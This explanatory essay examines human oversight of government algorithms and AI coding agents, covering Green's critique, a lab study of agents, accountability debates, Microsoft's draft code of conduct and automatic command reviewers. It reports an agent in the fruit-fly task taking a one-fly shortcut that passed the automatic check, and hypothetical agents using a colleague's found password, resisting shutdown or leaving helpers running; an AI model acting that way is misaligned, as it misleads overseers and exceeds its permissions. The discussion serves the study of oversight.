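Green surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other documents about human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted fully automated decisions, 14 stressed human discretion, and seven required "meaningful" involvement. He argues that all of them assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, and that people mostly can't. People tend to accept bad advice from algorithms and override good advice. For example, judges in several parts of the US often overrode recommendations to release defendants and treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.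 Green also cites evidence that training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it, so the awareness of this bias that Article 14 requires is unlikely to be enough.

Green also argues that an oversight rule can do harm beyond failing to prevent errors, because it makes a flawed system look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion in sentencing. It upheld Loomis's sentence on the grounds that the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that there is no reason to use the score if it isn't allowed to change any sentence, but if it is allowed to, the court's worries about errors and due process remain.

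Oversight rules can also shift blame. Detroit police arrested the wrong man after a facial recognition system produced a false match. The companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the officers. The chief said "it wasn't facial recognition that failed", though he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective and the commanding officer faced discipline. Green accepts that the officers investigated badly, but he holds the people who chose the system more responsible.

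His alternative is institutional oversight. Before an agency adopts an algorithm for important decisions, it must justify the choice in writing. Some uses would be off limits altogether. For the rest, the algorithm's role depends on how trustworthy it is and how much individual judgement the decision needs:

| | Little judgement needed | Much judgement needed |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mostly or only people | Only people |
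| More trustworthy algorithm | Mostly or only the algorithm | Mostly or only people |

Where the table says "mostly" people, the algorithm may contribute only if rigorous research shows that it helps them. An agency that relies on human overseers must also test whether they can do the job, first in laboratory experiments with ordinary people and then with the relevant professionals. It must keep monitoring the overseers afterwards. The public or an elected body must then approve the plan. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires similar approval from its city council for surveillance technology.

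Anthropic's experiment with approval prompts resembles the test Green wants, because it measured whether people could do the job the product gave them. But Anthropic ran it on its own product and decided for itself what to conclude, whereas Green would want somebody else to approve that decision.

Green's evidence comes mostly from programs that advise officials with a score or a match. People who oversee agents can do considerably better when they see how the agent's steps are connected, and Green calls the upper limit of human oversight an open question. But better oversight wouldn't answer his objection to systems that would be unjust even if they made no errors. The part of his proposal about public approval suits government agencies better than private firms. A firm could still adopt the other part by not relying on its overseers until it has tested them.

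### Right answers by the wrong method

Passi and Singh studied oversight in a computational biology laboratory for *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report that the research institute Data & Society published in July 2026. A team at the laboratory tests how well agents such as Claude Code and Codex carry out ordinary laboratory analyses.

One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and off. The laboratory averages the speed of each fly and then averages across the flies. The agent instead used one fly to represent the whole group. By chance, that fly's speed was close to the true average, so the answer passed the automatic check. The team discovered the shortcut only when it examined how the agent had reached the answer.

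In another task, the agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. The lead researcher first looked at a simple graph of the left and right front legs, which should alternate when a fly walks. If they didn't, he could tell at a glance that something was wrong, but only because he knew how flies walk. The graph wouldn't expose every mistake. Python numbers items from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame and still produce a plausible graph.

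Passi and Singh conclude that effective oversight has four components:

- **Knowledge** of what the agent can do and how it tends to fail.
- **Observation** of its intermediate steps as well as its results.
- **Control** over its permissions and its course of action.
- **Intervention** in time to prevent or repair the damage.

The last of these, intervention, depends on the other three. According to Passi and Singh, the companies that build agents concentrate on intervention, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of what the agent has done. They cite a team of five agents that exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. A user would have had to read text as long as a research paper to know whether to pause the agents.

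Users in this position risk becoming "liability sponges", who take the blame for failures that other people's choices made likely. To prevent this, Passi and Singh want organisations to specify who can stop an agent, revoke its access, inspect its records or require it to redo the work, and to give those people time and training. They also want organisations to secure a right to the relevant logs before adopting an agent, so that they don't depend on the seller's goodwill after an accident.

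The fieldwork shows that checking results can miss errors of method. But it used test tasks, and the laboratory cases don't include a user who took the blame for an agent's failure. The Detroit officers who were disciplined are a closer example, although they had made serious mistakes of their own.

### Why name a person who catches few errors?

A good reply to both criticisms is that catching errors is only part of a responsible person's role. A court can't fine a language model, and a rejected job applicant needs someone who has to explain the decision and can change it. Being answerable also affects what people do beforehand. A manager who will have to explain any lost work is more likely to ask whether backups exist. Similarly, few people think a finance director's signature on company accounts is pointless, even though the director hasn't checked every invoice.

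A finance director can hire auditors and change procedures, but a programmer who clicks through approval prompts usually can't change the reviewer's rules, the number of prompts or her own workload. Punishing her for missing a command would do little to prevent another miss. This supports holding someone with power over the system responsible, whether or not that person reviews each action.

A controller was working alone when the Überlingen collision happened. In 2007, a Swiss court convicted four employees, three of them managers, of the air traffic control company over the collision.

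### Microsoft's draft rules

On 14 September 2026, Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models that keeps some powers with people, whatever supervises the agent. BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026) reports that under the draft a model must never resist correction or shutdown, and that any breach of the code counts as a failure. A model should therefore leave a task unfinished rather than work around the rules. For example, if an agent can't delete a branch with its own login and finds a colleague's password in a file, it should leave the password alone and report that it couldn't delete the branch.

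*Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) adds that models must not expand their own goals, and that any agents they delegate work to must obey limits at least as strict and also shut down when told to. Without the delegation rule, a programmer could stop the main agent while three helper agents carried on deleting.

Microsoft's draft code of conduct on AI had no effect on existing models. *Microsoft underscores human oversight in draft code of conduct on AI* (Tilo, 2026) reports that the company planned to publish a revision towards the end of the year and use it to guide development from 2027. Training a model on a rule doesn't guarantee that it will obey. Even if a model always accepts shutdown, someone has to notice when to shut it down, and the organisation has to decide who has the authority to do so.

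### When a company's written policy stops being true

Suppose a software company's policy is that "a developer approves each action" its agents take. Even with manual approval, a developer would have decided on only about 7% of the Codex actions in OpenAI's snapshot, because the rest ran in the sandbox without review. With automatic review, the developer would have decided on 0.03%.

A company whose policy says developers approve every command may stop following it without choosing to. When Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code, the change applied to users who hadn't selected another mode, so a software update could make the policy false. If the company has told clients or auditors that developers approve everything, that statement is now false too. And if an agent destroys a client's data, the policy makes a developer responsible for a command they never saw.

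The company could turn automatic review off. That would make the policy more accurate, but it might well make the client's data less safe, because people catch so few dangerous commands. Alternatively, the company could rewrite the policy. An accurate version might read: "An automatic reviewer decides on actions outside the sandbox, except those we reserve for people. The head of engineering chose its settings and is responsible for them. Any developer can stop an agent, and the on-call engineer can revoke its access. The security team tests the reviewer every quarter with planted commands and keeps its decisions on record for a year."

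The head of engineering would then be answering for a program that its seller keeps changing. Anthropic, for example, has already relaxed some of its reviewer's default blocks. The company using the reviewer therefore needs to record which version and rules were in force when the reviewer approved an action, and a quarterly test may come too late if the rules change between tests.
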